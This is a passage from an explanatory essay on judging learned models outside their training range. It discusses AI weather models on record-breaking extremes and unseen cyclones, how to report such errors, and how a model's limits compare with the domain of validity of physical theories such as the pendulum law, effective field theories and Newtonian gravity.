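A tester can also measure how well a model, or a separate program, detects unfamiliar inputs. The tester mixes familiar and unfamiliar cases, sets a threshold that flags perhaps 5 percent of the familiar ones, and counts how many unfamiliar ones are flagged. This score doesn't depend on prediction errors. For the LEON network, a detector that flags every swing above the training range would get a perfect score in a test of wide swings, even though LEON's typical error just above that range is only 2.8 degrees. The same detector would miss the longer rod, which made LEON's predictions badly wrong.

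Suppose a model predicts well on 600 of 1,000 unfamiliar inputs and badly on the other 400. One detector flags 900 of the inputs, including 300 of those with bad predictions. Another flags only the 400 with bad predictions. The first is much better at recognising unfamiliar inputs, but the second is more useful for deciding which predictions to trust. A tester should therefore report the detection rate and the prediction error separately, along with the error on the inputs that the detector did not flag.

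### Record-breaking weather

Zhang and colleagues published the largest test of model performance on values outside the training range, a study of record-breaking weather, in *Science Advances* in April 2026. They compared three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. All four give a single forecast rather than a range of possible outcomes.

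The records come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Zhang and colleagues divided the land outside Antarctica into 244,450 grid cells and found the highest and lowest values in each cell for each calendar month from 1979 to 2017. A temperature in August 2020 counts as a heat record if it is above every August temperature in that cell during those years. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. A single heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells and on several days, so these records are not independent events.

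Over all the 2020 data, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast is made), and all three AI models predicted wind better at nearly all of them. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was more accurate than all three at nearly every lead time. The gap was widest in forecasts a few days ahead and narrowed beyond five days.

The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. They predicted temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold ones, and they forecast fewer records than occurred. HRES also underestimated heat and wind records slightly, but its error on cold records stayed nearly constant as the margin grew. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the AI models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme values in their training data.

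### Testing the study

The GraphCast forecasts for 2020 came from a version trained on data up to 2019. Some of the "records" may therefore lie inside its training range, because 2018 or 2019 might already have been hotter. This should have helped GraphCast, so it can't explain why HRES did better, but it makes the comparison a less clean test of extrapolation. For 2018, forecasts were available from a GraphCast version trained only on data up to 2017, and the results followed the same pattern. FuXi forecasts were not available for that year.

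The other concern is the forecaster's dilemma, because the researchers chose the cases by their outcomes. HRES was also ahead when they chose cases by forecast, but that check covers far fewer cases, only those that both HRES and the AI model had forecast as records. It also tests only one AI model, an operational version of GraphCast further trained on data from 2016 to 2021. That period includes the test year, which again should have favoured GraphCast.

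*Beyond the record* revisited the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid, with records that ran to 2019. For temperature, the ranking depended on which data served as the truth. All three AI models had smaller errors than HRES against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors against ECMWF's own operational analyses. The ranking changed in this way even for heat records that both forecasts had predicted. HRES's advantage on wind was more robust. It had the smaller error on observed wind records against both data sets, although the AI models did better against ERA5 on wind records that both forecasts had predicted.

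The steadily growing error is also weaker evidence of a cap than it seems. Models like GraphCast are trained to minimise squared error, so the ideal forecast is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a share *u* of the variance in temperature is unpredictable at a given lead time. If the predictable and unpredictable parts both follow bell curves, then on days that turn out *d* degrees above normal, the ideal forecast is too low by an average of *u* × *d*. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, *u* is two-thirds, so the ideal forecast's average shortfall grows by two-thirds of a unit for each extra unit of outcome, even though the forecast has no cap.

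The slope is therefore more informative than the growth itself. A model that could never predict anything above the old record would fall one degree further short for each extra degree of margin. If temperatures typically vary by 5 degrees and the unpredictable part two days ahead is typically 1.5 degrees, *u* is 0.09, and the best forecast falls only 0.09 degrees further short. A slope near 1 would then be good evidence of a cap, while a slope near 0.09 would be no evidence at all. (This assumes that extreme days are as predictable as ordinary ones, which may not be true.)

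HRES is a single run of a physics-based model, so its forecast can be above or below the average of the possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* found that in more than 80 percent of heat records, HRES was above the average of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, a set of about 50 runs. Selecting days by their outcome therefore favours HRES.

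Comparing ensembles with ensembles avoids this mismatch. In the same study, 39 to 45 percent of heat records in 2022 were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with only 9 to 17 percent for the AI ensemble WeatherNext 2. The difference was smaller when forecasts were compared with weather station measurements, at 62 to 63 percent for the physics-based ensemble and 50 to 52 percent for the AI models.

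*Beyond the record* scored four AI ensembles on all cases in 2022, using only the part of each forecast beyond a threshold. With the threshold at the old heat record, their two-day forecasts scored 18 to 34 percent better than those of the physics-based ensemble. When the researchers raised the threshold by two standard deviations of the local yearly extremes, the advantage rose to between 55 and 62 percent.

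The larger figure is based on only 28 heat exceedances, compared with 5,129 at the old record, so it is weak evidence against a cap. At the higher threshold, the physics-based ensemble also predicted exceedances about eight times as often as they occurred, so the AI models could score better just by raising fewer false alarms. Even at the old record, about 99 percent of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from cases in which no record was broken. The AI ensembles are clearly competitive on record heat, but their better scores don't show that they predict the most extreme heat accurately when it occurs.

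### Storms stronger than any in training

*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) points out that weather that breaks a record in one place may have happened elsewhere. A local record may therefore not be new to a model trained on the whole globe, so researchers have to control the training data to test whether a model can extrapolate.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) measured performance outside the regime by retraining FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on weather from 1979 to 2015. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that it is missing from the data. They removed every sample with a tropical cyclone of Category 3, 4 or 5, the three strongest classes, from one version's training data. For other versions, they removed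 only the samples with such storms in the North Atlantic, or only those with such storms in the western Pacific. They then tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

The version of FourCastNet trained without any strong storms couldn't forecast the Category 5 storms. The versions whose training data lacked strong storms in only one ocean basin had some skill in every basin, including that one. FourCastNet could therefore apply some of what it learned about strong storms to a new place, but it hadn't learned from weaker storms how strong ones behave. This is the best evidence so far of a failure to extrapolate, because the researchers knew exactly which storms were missing from the training data. However, it comes from one older model that gives a single forecast, and newer models may behave differently.

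*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same distinction to the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. It defines *extrapolation* as predicting an unprecedented event from weaker events in the same place, and *translocation* as predicting it from similar events elsewhere that were at least as strong.

In ERA5, rainfall averaged over a 100-kilometre square around Dubai peaked at 60 millimetres in 12 hours, compared with a maximum of 33 millimetres for that area in the training data. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS both predicted a peak of more than 50 millimetres. FuXi got the timing and location right, but its predicted peak was below 33 millimetres. The wind and humidity near Dubai were each within their local range in the training data, but strong southerly winds and very moist air together carried more moisture north than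 at any time in that data.

Sun and colleagues found no evidence that GraphCast and AIFS extrapolated when they forecast the Dubai storm. The training data contained many storms of the same kind between 20 and 50 degrees north, with as much rain or more, and Sun and colleagues conclude that the models probably used translocation. A tester who looked only at Dubai would have concluded that the models had extrapolated.

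The evidence for this is less direct than in the cyclone study, because retraining GraphCast or AIFS from scratch without those storms would have cost too much. The researchers instead fine-tuned a model on altered data and calculated which parts of the globe influence its forecasts for Dubai. That calculation doesn't show which past storms the model learned from. FuXi's result also shows that similar storms in the training data don't guarantee a good forecast.

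A tester should therefore compare each unusual case with the whole training set, not only with local history. If the set contains similar cases of equal strength from elsewhere, a good prediction is at most evidence of translocation. Such a prediction is still valuable to people in Dubai, but it doesn't show that the model can predict a storm stronger than any in the training set.

### Newer results on cyclones

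In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested three recent AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. For each storm, they calculated how much probability each ensemble had given to the places where the storm went. In 2025, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, did better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on about 90 percent of the storms they could compare, and an operational version of GenCast did better on 78 percent. For the 2021 to 2023 storms, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 did better than ECMWF's ensemble on 68 percent, and FourCastNet 3 did better on 58 percent.

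These percentages cover 41 of the 53 storms from 2025 and leave out storms that too few members of an ensemble predicted. They also count only the ensemble members in which tracking software could find the storm. This doesn't seem to have hidden a weakness of the AI models in 2025, because the software found the storm in 79 percent of FGN's members, compared with 66 percent of the physics-based ensemble's.

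The two operational AI models were worse at predicting strength. They put the strongest winds in the right places more often than the physics-based ensemble did, but predicted peak winds that were too weak, especially earlier in the forecast. The relationship between wind and pressure was still realistic. Storms with stronger winds had lower central pressure, with a rank correlation of −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in ECMWF's analyses.

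These results don't contradict the experiment with FourCastNet. The newer models had trained on decades of weather that included strong cyclones, so the test measures how well they predict rare events rather than unseen ones. The weak winds may also come from the training data. ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, and the AI models' storms were about as weak as ERA5's even after further training on ECMWF's operational analyses, which contain stronger storms. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a system that also trained on a dedicated cyclone database, and reports that it predicts intensity better than specialised regional models. This suggests better data can correct much of the weakness, although the system may have improved for other reasons too.

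### Does accuracy inside the regime predict accuracy outside?

If performance inside the regime predicted performance outside it, testers could avoid much of the work of testing outside it. In 2021, John Miller and colleagues compared many image classifiers on familiar test sets and on altered ones, such as new photographs collected in a slightly different way. The classifiers that did better on the familiar images usually did better on the altered ones too. When the two accuracies were plotted against each other on rescaled axes, the points often lay close to a straight line, a pattern they called *accuracy on the line*. They also found exceptions, including some kinds of artificially corrupted images.

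Knowing that such a line exists helps a tester rank models, but not predict how much accuracy each will lose. One model might fall from 90 to 70 percent and another from 95 to 80. To estimate the drop for a third model, the tester first has to locate the line using test cases from outside the regime. The three pendulum networks show the same limitation. Their ranking was the same in every energy band, with LEON the most accurate and the plain network the least. But the transformer's error was almost seven times LEON's inside the training range and only 1.1 times LEON's on over-the-top swings.

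The weather studies contain several exceptions even to the ranking. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, all versions of FourCastNet were about equally accurate on global weather, including the one that couldn't forecast Category 5 storms. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks from 2020 to 2024 better overall than physics-based models but did worse on the rare storms that suddenly changed direction, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

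The ranking can also reverse in the AI models' favour. For wind forecasts two days ahead, two of the four AI ensembles in *Beyond the record*, ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast, were nearly 20 percent worse than the physics-based ensemble over all cases. But they were 19 and 16 percent better, respectively, on the part of the forecast beyond the old wind record.

These reversals are not surprising, because rare events have little effect on an overall average. Chalumeau and colleagues cite an estimate that cyclones occupy about 0.5 percent of the grid points in global climate simulations. If a model's error doubled at those points and stayed the same everywhere else, its average error would rise by only about half a percent. Two models can therefore have nearly the same average error and very different skill on cyclones, particularly if only one was trained on strong storms or only one contains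 physical equations. Accuracy inside the regime is a more reasonable guide to accuracy outside it when the models have similar designs and were trained on the same data, but even then testing outside the regime is worthwhile.

### What to report

A single average error over everything outside the regime depends on which cases the tester included, so it is more useful to report the error at several distances from the regime. For the pendulum, the distance can be the number of degrees beyond the widest training swing. For weather, *Beyond the record* divides the margin above the old record by the standard deviation of that month's yearly extremes in that place, because a margin of 2 degrees is more unusual where those extremes vary by 1 degree than where they vary by 4. When the distance depends on the outcome, as this one does, the tester should avoid the forecaster's dilemma by raising the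 threshold in steps and scoring every case at each step, as that study does. The tester should also report the number of cases at each distance and, if neighbouring cases belong to the same storm or heatwave, the number of separate events.

The direction of the error also matters to users. A heat forecast that is always too low is more dangerous than one that is too high half the time, even if the average error size is the same. A consistent direction can help explain the error, as it does for a network that has learned to give every pendulum swing the period of a very small one.

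A reader needs a baseline to judge whether an error is large. A baseline is a simple or established alternative tested on the same cases. The table compares that pendulum network with a rule that assumes every wider swing takes as long as one from 20 degrees, the widest in training. The errors are calculated for a one-metre rod, and both methods predict the end of the tenth swing too early.

| Starting angle | Distance beyond training | Network's error after ten swings | Baseline's error after ten swings |
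|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 10° | 0.35 s | 0.20 s |
| 60° | 40° | 1.5 s | 1.3 s |
| 90° | 70° | 3.6 s | 3.5 s |

The network is less accurate than the baseline at every distance, so it has learned nothing useful about the timing of wide swings. Without that comparison, its error at 30 degrees, about a third of a second in 20 seconds, might have looked respectable.

Some baselines are themselves unreliable outside the regime. A forecast based on how often each temperature occurred in the past gives zero probability to any temperature beyond the record, so beating it there shows little about a model's skill. *Beyond the record* uses the physics-based ensemble as its baseline instead, but that ensemble's false alarms made the AI models look better at extreme thresholds. The tester should therefore publish the baseline's errors as well as the percentage improvement over it.

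The report also has to name the data used as ground truth, because errors in those data can matter more for extremes than for ordinary cases. In the 2022 study of record heat, ERA5 contained 622,799 record-breaking cases, and only 317,268 of them were also records in ECMWF's operational analyses.

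## How does this differ from judging a physical theory?

Newtonian mechanics is also accurate only within limits. Its formula for kinetic energy is 0.75 percent too low at a tenth of the speed of light and 19 percent too low at half that speed. Engineers still use it to design bridges and aircraft, and physicists call it approximately true. A theory's *domain of validity* is the set of conditions under which physicists know or expect it to hold to a given accuracy. This sounds like the reliable regime of a learned model.

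But people don't treat learned models and physical theories alike. The pendulum network trained on swings of up to 20 degrees may predict those swings as well as the textbook law does, yet hardly anyone would call it an approximately true theory of pendulums. One reason is that a physicist can work out where the textbook law fails without first observing the failure.

### Calculating an error in advance

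According to the textbook law, a pendulum of length *L* takes a time of 2π√(*L*/*g*) to swing out and back, where *g* is the strength of gravity. The formula doesn't include the width of the swing. The law comes from a fuller equation of motion, in which gravity pulls the weight back in proportion to the sine of its angle from the vertical. For small angles, the sine is almost equal to the angle in radians, and replacing the sine with the angle makes the equation easy to solve.

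The sine of an angle θ is θ − θ³/6 plus smaller terms, so the true pull is slightly weaker than the replacement assumes, and the swing takes slightly longer. Solving the equation with the θ³/6 term included gives a period longer than the textbook value by a fraction of about θ²/16, where θ is now the widest angle of the swing. The table compares this estimate with the exact excess.

| Starting angle | Estimated excess (θ²/16) | Exact excess |
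|---|---|---|
| 20° | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 60° | 6.9% | 7.3% |
| 90° | 15% | 18% |
| 160° | 49% | 101% |

The same formula gives the boundary for any error limit. If the period has to be right to within 1 percent, θ can be at most 0.4 radians, or about 23 degrees. The estimate gets worse for wide swings, but by then the estimated error is so large that a physicist knows not to rely on the law. The trained network has no counterpart to θ²/16, so someone has to film wide swings to find its boundary.

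The calculation covers only the error from the small-angle approximation. It assumes a rigid rod, no friction and no air, and can't show whether those assumptions are wrong. It also depends on the fuller equation being right. For more than two centuries, physicists had no fuller theory from which to calculate the error of Newtonian mechanics as a whole, and nothing in Newton's laws indicates that they fail near the speed of light. Physicists learned this from experiments and from Einstein's theory, which then let them calculate the error at each speed. Physicists may therefore be unable to calculate a theory's limits until they have its successor.

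### Effective field theories

Modern particle physicists often build a theory's limits into the theory itself. An *effective field theory* describes particles and forces up to some energy and leaves out heavier particles that matter only above it. A simple example is Enrico Fermi's 1930s theory of beta decay, which treats the decay of a neutron as if it happened at a single point. Physicists now know that a heavy particle, the W boson, carries the interaction. Its mass corresponds to an energy of about 80 GeV (billion electronvolts).

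Leaving out the W boson causes an error of roughly (*E*/*M*)², where *E* is the energy of the process and *M* is the energy corresponding to the boson's mass. For a decay that releases a thousandth of a GeV, the error is less than a billionth. At 40 GeV it is about a quarter, and near 80 GeV the theory is no use.

More generally, physicists write a prediction as a series in powers of a small ratio, such as the particles' momentum divided by the scale at which the theory breaks down. *Introduction to Effective Field Theories* (2018) gives the rule that a calculation up to the *n*th power of the ratio leaves an error about the size of the next power. With a ratio of 0.1, a second-order calculation is off by about 0.1 percent and a third-order one by about 0.01 percent.

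A theory's breakdown scale is where it stops describing the world. *Scattering Observables from Few-Body Densities and Application in Light Nuclei* (2026) explains that the lightest particle or excitation the theory leaves out sets this scale. Many physicists call it the cutoff, as *An Introduction to Effective Field Theories* (2020) mentions, but they also use that word for an artificial limit that keeps calculations from giving infinite answers and doesn't mark where the theory fails.

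Carter, Furnstahl and colleagues (2026), in *Neglecting correlations leads to misestimated model errors in EFT predictions*, use a toy example in which the truth is a known function, [½ + tan(π*x*/2)]². The "effective theory" is a polynomial in *x*, which stands for the small ratio, and it breaks down at *x* = 1, where the function becomes infinite. They treat the omitted coefficients as random numbers whose typical size they set to 5 in their fits. If the polynomial stops at *x*³, its error should be about 5*x*⁴. The table compares this estimate with the actual error of a polynomial whose coefficients are exactly right.

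| *x* | True value | Estimated error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 |
| 0.3 | 1.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 46 | 3 | 42 |

The estimate is good well below the breakdown scale but much too small close to it. It could also have been wrong at small *x* if the next coefficient had been unusually large, so this kind of error bar depends on an assumption about terms nobody has calculated.

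In real applications, physicists have to fit the coefficients to measurements. The missing terms then cause errors both by distorting the fitted coefficients and by being absent from the prediction itself. Physicists usually treat these two errors as independent. Carter and colleagues found that they partly cancelled in the toy example, so the true uncertainty was smaller than either one alone, and the standard method would have given error bars that were too wide.

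Physicists can even estimate the breakdown scale from the theory's successive approximations. *Inferring the breakdown scales of the chiral expansions for $g_A$ and $m_N$* (Ekström, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) does this for an effective theory of protons, neutrons and pions. It infers the scale from how fast the terms shrink in the series for two quantities, the mass of a proton or neutron and the strength with which it takes part in beta decay. The inferred breakdown scale was about 490 MeV (million electronvolts) for the mass but only about 230 MeV for the beta-decay strength, apparently because the theory leaves out the Delta, a relative of the proton that is only about 290 MeV heavier.

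At the real pion mass of 139 MeV, the ratio is therefore about 0.28 for the mass and 0.6 for the decay strength. After four orders, the rule of thumb gives a remaining error of about 0.2 percent for the mass and 8 percent for the decay strength. The theory has a different limit for each quantity, just as LEON's reliable regime depends on the quantity and time span the tester asks about.

*Assessing Theory Uncertainties in EFT Power Countings from Residual Cutoff Dependence* (2015) argues that theorists should make these calculations to estimate their uncertainties independently of the data they want to explain, because nobody would trust an experiment without error bars. Such estimates are difficult to make for a neural network. Enlarging it or training it for longer produces another network, which need not differ from the first in any predictable way, so there is no next term whose size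 a developer could estimate.

### Neptune and Mercury

A learned model is scored only in the regime where its predictions are reliable, so its answers elsewhere don't count for or against it. Physicists do almost the opposite with a candidate theory, giving it the most credit for predictions that succeed far from the data that suggested it.

Newton published his laws in 1687, when no one knew of any planet beyond Saturn. By the 1840s, astronomers had found that Uranus was drifting from the path they had calculated with those laws. Urbain Le Verrier assumed that the laws were right and worked out where an unseen planet would have to be to cause the drift. In September 1846, Johann Galle searched that part of the sky from Berlin and found Neptune within a degree of the predicted position.

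Le Verrier also studied Mercury. The point where its orbit comes closest to the Sun, the *perihelion*, moves around the Sun by about 575 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The pull of the other planets accounts for all but 43 of these arcseconds. He again proposed an unseen planet, which astronomers named Vulcan and searched for but never found. In 1915 Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity, general relativity, accounts for the missing 43 arcseconds without an extra planet.

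The discrepancy would take about 8,400 years to add up to one degree. Someone testing a learned model of the planets with an error limit of one degree would not have noticed it. It mattered for Newton's theory because that theory was supposed to apply to every planet, to any accuracy. Physicists were right to look for an overlooked cause before dropping the theory, since that approach had worked with Neptune. But they couldn't dismiss Mercury as a case where the theory wasn't expected to predict well.

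Physicists now place Mercury's perihelion outside the domain of validity of Newtonian gravity if the required accuracy is a few arcseconds per century. General relativity fixes this boundary with a formula that also applies to cases that played no part in drawing it, which makes this different from excluding Mercury only because the prediction failed. For Earth, for example, the formula gives an extra perihelion movement of about 3.8 arcseconds per century, which nobody could have worked out just by excluding Mercury.

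### Reusing the parts of a theory

The quantity *g* in the pendulum law also applies to things other than pendulums. If a one-metre pendulum takes 2.006 seconds to swing out and back, *g* is 9.81 metres per second squared, and a stone dropped from 20 metres should take about two seconds to land. In 1672 the astronomer Jean Richer found that a pendulum clock that had kept time in Paris lost about two and a half minutes a day in Cayenne, near the equator. Newton took this as evidence that gravity is weaker there and that Earth bulges at the equator.

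The network predicts the same swings, but it returns only positions. Its user can't extract a value for gravity and apply it to a falling stone without more work. Reuse also makes a theory easier to test. If pendulums, falling stones and the Moon's orbit all gave different values for the strength of Earth's gravity, physicists would know something was wrong, even if each prediction fit its own data well.

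A physicist's 2024 essay, *Generalizing a Black Box Theory*, draws this contrast between the Standard Model, the current theory of particles and their interactions, and large language models. People fit both to a lot of data and use both to make predictions. But physicists can also use the fields and particles in the Standard Model to understand atoms, stars or nuclear reactors. A language model may predict what someone will write next, but it doesn't predict how the neurons in that person's brain connect. The essay credits the writer Dan Elton with the underlying point that true explanations generalise.

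The essay then weakens its own contrast. People do generalise from language models, by asking them questions about mathematics or geography to see what they have learned. Scientists often use simulations in the same way, running a model of the climate or of young stars under many conditions to look for patterns, without expecting any single run to match reality. An experiment is similar, because the experimenter varies the inputs to nature and records the results.

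These are fair points about how people discover things, but the difference in evidence remains. When a climate simulation shows that a cloud of sulphur cools the planet, a scientist can look up the equations for sunlight and sulphur particles and check them in a laboratory. Nobody can yet do this for most learned models. The orbit transformer is a borderline case, since a simple readout recovered much of the force from its activations even though the fine-tuned model failed to apply Newton's law.

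### Does success within a domain justify belief?

Scientific realists hold that a theory's success is good evidence for the unobservable things it describes, such as electrons. Their opponents point out that many successful theories of the past described things that don't exist. Effective theories suggest a more cautious realism, in which we trust a theory only about the scales at which it works.

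Porter Williams (2017) defends this view in *Scientific Realism Made Effective*. He thinks philosophers of physics should ask what our world is approximately like, given that a theory is approximately true. They usually ask what the world would be like if the theory were true in every respect. Answering Williams's question requires separating the parts of a theory that describe something from the by-products of its mathematics. For this he borrows the philosopher William Wimsatt's criterion of *robustness*, which is to accept as real the things that people can detect, measure or derive in several independent ways. The standard example is Jean Perrin's case for molecules in the early twentieth century. Several quite different experiments gave him nearly the same number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance.

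One of Williams's examples comes from computer calculations in particle physics, which replace continuous space and time with a grid. If physicists put one kind of particle, such as a quark, on a four-dimensional grid in the simplest way, the equations describe 16 kinds. Better methods confine the 15 extra kinds to a part of the equations that shrinks with the grid spacing. That part also differs between methods, while the physical particle stays the same. Physicists therefore have good reason to believe in that particle but not in the other 15.

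The grid also makes some directions special, which contradicts relativity. If its spacing were 10⁻³⁵ metres, the effects at the scale of a proton, 10⁻¹⁵ metres, would be reduced by some power of 10⁻²⁰. So someone can have strong evidence about the larger scale while knowing almost nothing about the smaller one. Rivat (2020), in *Effective Theories and Infinite Idealizations*, argues that effective theories throughout physics, not only in quantum field theory, contain limits of this sort.

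James Fraser makes a similar argument in *Towards a Realist View of Quantum Field Theory*. Physicists can change many details of the Standard Model at very high energies without noticeably changing its predictions for current experiments. The model's successes are therefore evidence only for the features that physicists can't change without spoiling those predictions, and these features concern relatively large distances.

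Laura Ruetsche objected to this kind of argument in *Renormalization Group Realism* (2018), and Fraser discusses two of her objections. First, the mathematics compares a theory only with rivals in a certain family. A future theory of gravity at tiny distances may not belong to that family, and scientists have often failed to think of the theory that later replaced their own. Second, the features that survive may only summarise what detectors record, in which case believing in them would be no different from believing the theory's predictions.

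Fraser concedes that the mathematics can't defeat historical scepticism by itself, though he thinks it lets today's physicists explore possible theories more systematically than their predecessors could. On the second objection, he accepts that realists still need to say precisely what an effective theory describes beyond the measurements.

Ruetsche has since questioned the mathematics too. The Standard Model contains only *renormalizable* interactions, a rare and well-behaved kind. Physicists usually explain this by showing that all other interactions fade as they move from very high energies to lower ones. In *A Problem of Scale* (2025), she argues that most of the fading may come from a convention. The strengths of different interactions have different units, so physicists compare them by multiplying each strength by a power of some energy. If they lower that energy along with the energy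 under study, the nonrenormalizable interactions fade, but if they keep it fixed, this source of fading disappears. She adds that the usual explanation would lead us to expect effective theories in general to be renormalizable, but Fermi's theory of beta decay isn't.

This seriously challenges one explanation of why the Standard Model looks as it does, but it weakens the error estimates much less. The estimate for beta decay uses the ratio of the decay's energy to the W boson's mass. Physicists have measured both, so no choice of convention can change the ratio.

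Realists about effective theories therefore have the better case for saying that protons and electrons exist at the scales where physicists study them. The argument doesn't carry over easily to a learned model. A developer could retrain a network several times, with different designs, and look for internal quantities that recur. But recurrence is weaker evidence here than it was for Perrin, because the networks share their training data and could all learn the same wrong period.

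### Cartwright's banknote

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright holds that a law of physics can be literally true without being universal. In *Fundamentalism vs the Patchwork of Laws* (1994), she borrows Otto Neurath's example of a 1,000-dollar bill swept by the wind across a square in Vienna. Mechanics gives the force of gravity on the bill, but physicists have no mechanical model of the wind's full effect on it. Most would say that such a model exists in principle. Cartwright replies that the successes of mechanics don't support this belief, because they all come from situations that mechanics can model. They show that the theory is true in its domain, but not how large that domain is.

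On her view, a theory doesn't apply to a situation for which no good model is available, so a bad prediction there doesn't count against it. This is very close to scoring a learned model only inside its regime. Cartwright answers the objection that aeroplanes fly in the same wind by saying that engineers build aeroplanes to fit the models they have, whereas the banknote wasn't designed to fit one.

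To illustrate a law that depends on such arrangements, she describes a pulse of light that keeps its shape over long distances in an optical fibre. Pulses normally spread as they travel, and they keep their shape only if the fibre and the laser match so well that a second effect, which narrows the pulse, cancels the spreading. Someone who studied only well-matched equipment might conclude that light pulses in good fibres never spread. In her later book, *The Dappled World* (1999), Cartwright extends the point to laws of nature in general, which she thinks arise only under very special arrangements.

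Lipton describes Cartwright's central argument as one from failure. Scientists have tried and failed to build precise models of many ordinary situations, which is evidence against complete laws, though such laws might exist without anyone ever finding them. Hoefer's *For Fundamentalism* defends the opposite view, that all physical phenomena follow universal laws.

The gradual cases favour Hoefer. In a vacuum, a banknote falls exactly like a coin. If an experimenter slowly lets air in, the note's fall departs from the coin's little by little, as we would expect if air adds a force and the law stays the same. Cartwright could answer that a vacuum chamber is another special arrangement, and that still air is very different from the wind in a gusty square. That is true, but predictions of where the note will land also fail because its path depends on small details of the wind and the paper's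 shape that nobody measures. Such a failure is poor evidence about the law, just as a wrong two-week weather forecast is poor evidence against the equations of fluid motion.

Cartwright's warning applies to learned models even if she is wrong about mechanics. A robot's model that predicts perfectly in a laboratory may depend on the level table, the good lighting or the clean objects, and its developers may not know which.

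### Where the contrast weakens

Many models called physics-based are partly fitted to data. ECMWF's HRES forecast, for example, divides the atmosphere into cells about nine kilometres wide. A single cloud is often smaller than that, so the program can't calculate it from the equations of motion. Instead, the program uses simplified formulas for the average effect of clouds in each cell, and the developers adjust some of the constants in those formulas until the forecasts match observations. No one can derive how far those constants will hold in a much warmer climate. HRES's advantage over three AI models on record-breaking weather therefore doesn't show that the derived equations alone were responsible.

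Some physical laws only describe a pattern in data. For example, a spring stretches in proportion to its load up to a point, which engineers first found by overloading springs. Such a law may be as useful as the pendulum formula, but until someone explains why it holds, we have to find its limits by testing, as we do with a network.

A formula can also succeed beyond its original data without being a true theory. In the eighteenth century, astronomers noticed that the planets' distances from the Sun roughly follow the formula 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ, in multiples of Earth's distance. Nobody knew why, but the formula also roughly predicted the distances of two bodies discovered later.

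| Object | Found in | Formula | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranus | 1781 | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Ceres | 1801 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Neptune | 1846 | 38.8 | 30.1 |

Someone testing this rule in 1801 would have found two impressive successes and no failures. But the rule was a pattern with no explanation, and when Le Verrier used it as the starting point for estimating the unseen planet's distance, the orbit he calculated was about a fifth too large. He was still right about where in the sky to look, which depended mostly on Newton's laws. A few correct extrapolations are thus weak evidence for a theory if a lucky pattern could also have produced them. They are stronger evidence if the theory fixes the answer precisely and succeeds on many different kinds of problem.

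Developers can give learned models some features of a theory. Suppose a robot's model predicts how blocks move when pushed on a level, uniform table, and its designers build it so that rotating the input always rotates the prediction by the same angle. If the real physics has the same symmetry, the model's error for an eastward push must equal its error for the matching northward push. The designers can then extend the reliable regime from northward to eastward pushes without testing any eastward ones. This limit is derived in the same sense as θ²/16 and has the same weakness, since it fails without warning if the table slopes.

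LEON's built-in structure probably explains why it stayed accurate well beyond its training range. But a built-in conservation law guarantees only that the model conserves some quantity, which may differ from the true energy wherever training data were missing. LEON also didn't take the rod's length as an input, so it could not adjust when the rod was lengthened from 1 to 1.3 metres. The textbook formula includes the length, *L*, and gives a period 14 percent longer for the longer rod.

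The difference between a theory and a learned model therefore depends on whether someone can predict how the error will grow and justify that prediction with something other than the test results. It doesn't depend on whether the model uses equations or a neural network. The pendulum law meets this standard well, a weather code meets it in some parts but not in others, and most current neural networks meet it poorly.

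### Two standards

If a learned model is offered as a tool for a declared use, the tester checks only whether it is accurate enough for that use. If its developer offers it as a candidate theory of how something works, it has to predict cases unlike those it learned from, and failures on those cases count against it. A network that has learned to give every swing of a one-metre pendulum the same period could be judged either way.

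| Test | As a tool for swings of up to 20° | As a theory of pendulums |
|---|---|---|
| 15° swing, period within 1% | Success | Weak support |
| 60° swing, period 7% too short | Outside the declared use | Failure |
| 1.3-metre rod, period 12% too short | Outside the declared use | Failure |

The right standard depends on what the model is used for. A clockmaker who needs the period of small swings has no reason to reject this network for being wrong about large ones. A scientist who wants to learn about gravity from it needs more than correct predictions for small swings, because many wrong theories would also make them.

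The developer has to choose before the tests, for the same reason the tester has to fix the regime before scoring. Otherwise the developer can present every success outside the training data as a sign that the model has discovered the underlying physics, and dismiss every failure there as outside the intended use.

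## What happens when an agent acts on the model's claims?

A model can pass every test for its declared use and still lead an agent into bad decisions, because a planner tends to pick actions for which the model's predictions are too optimistic.

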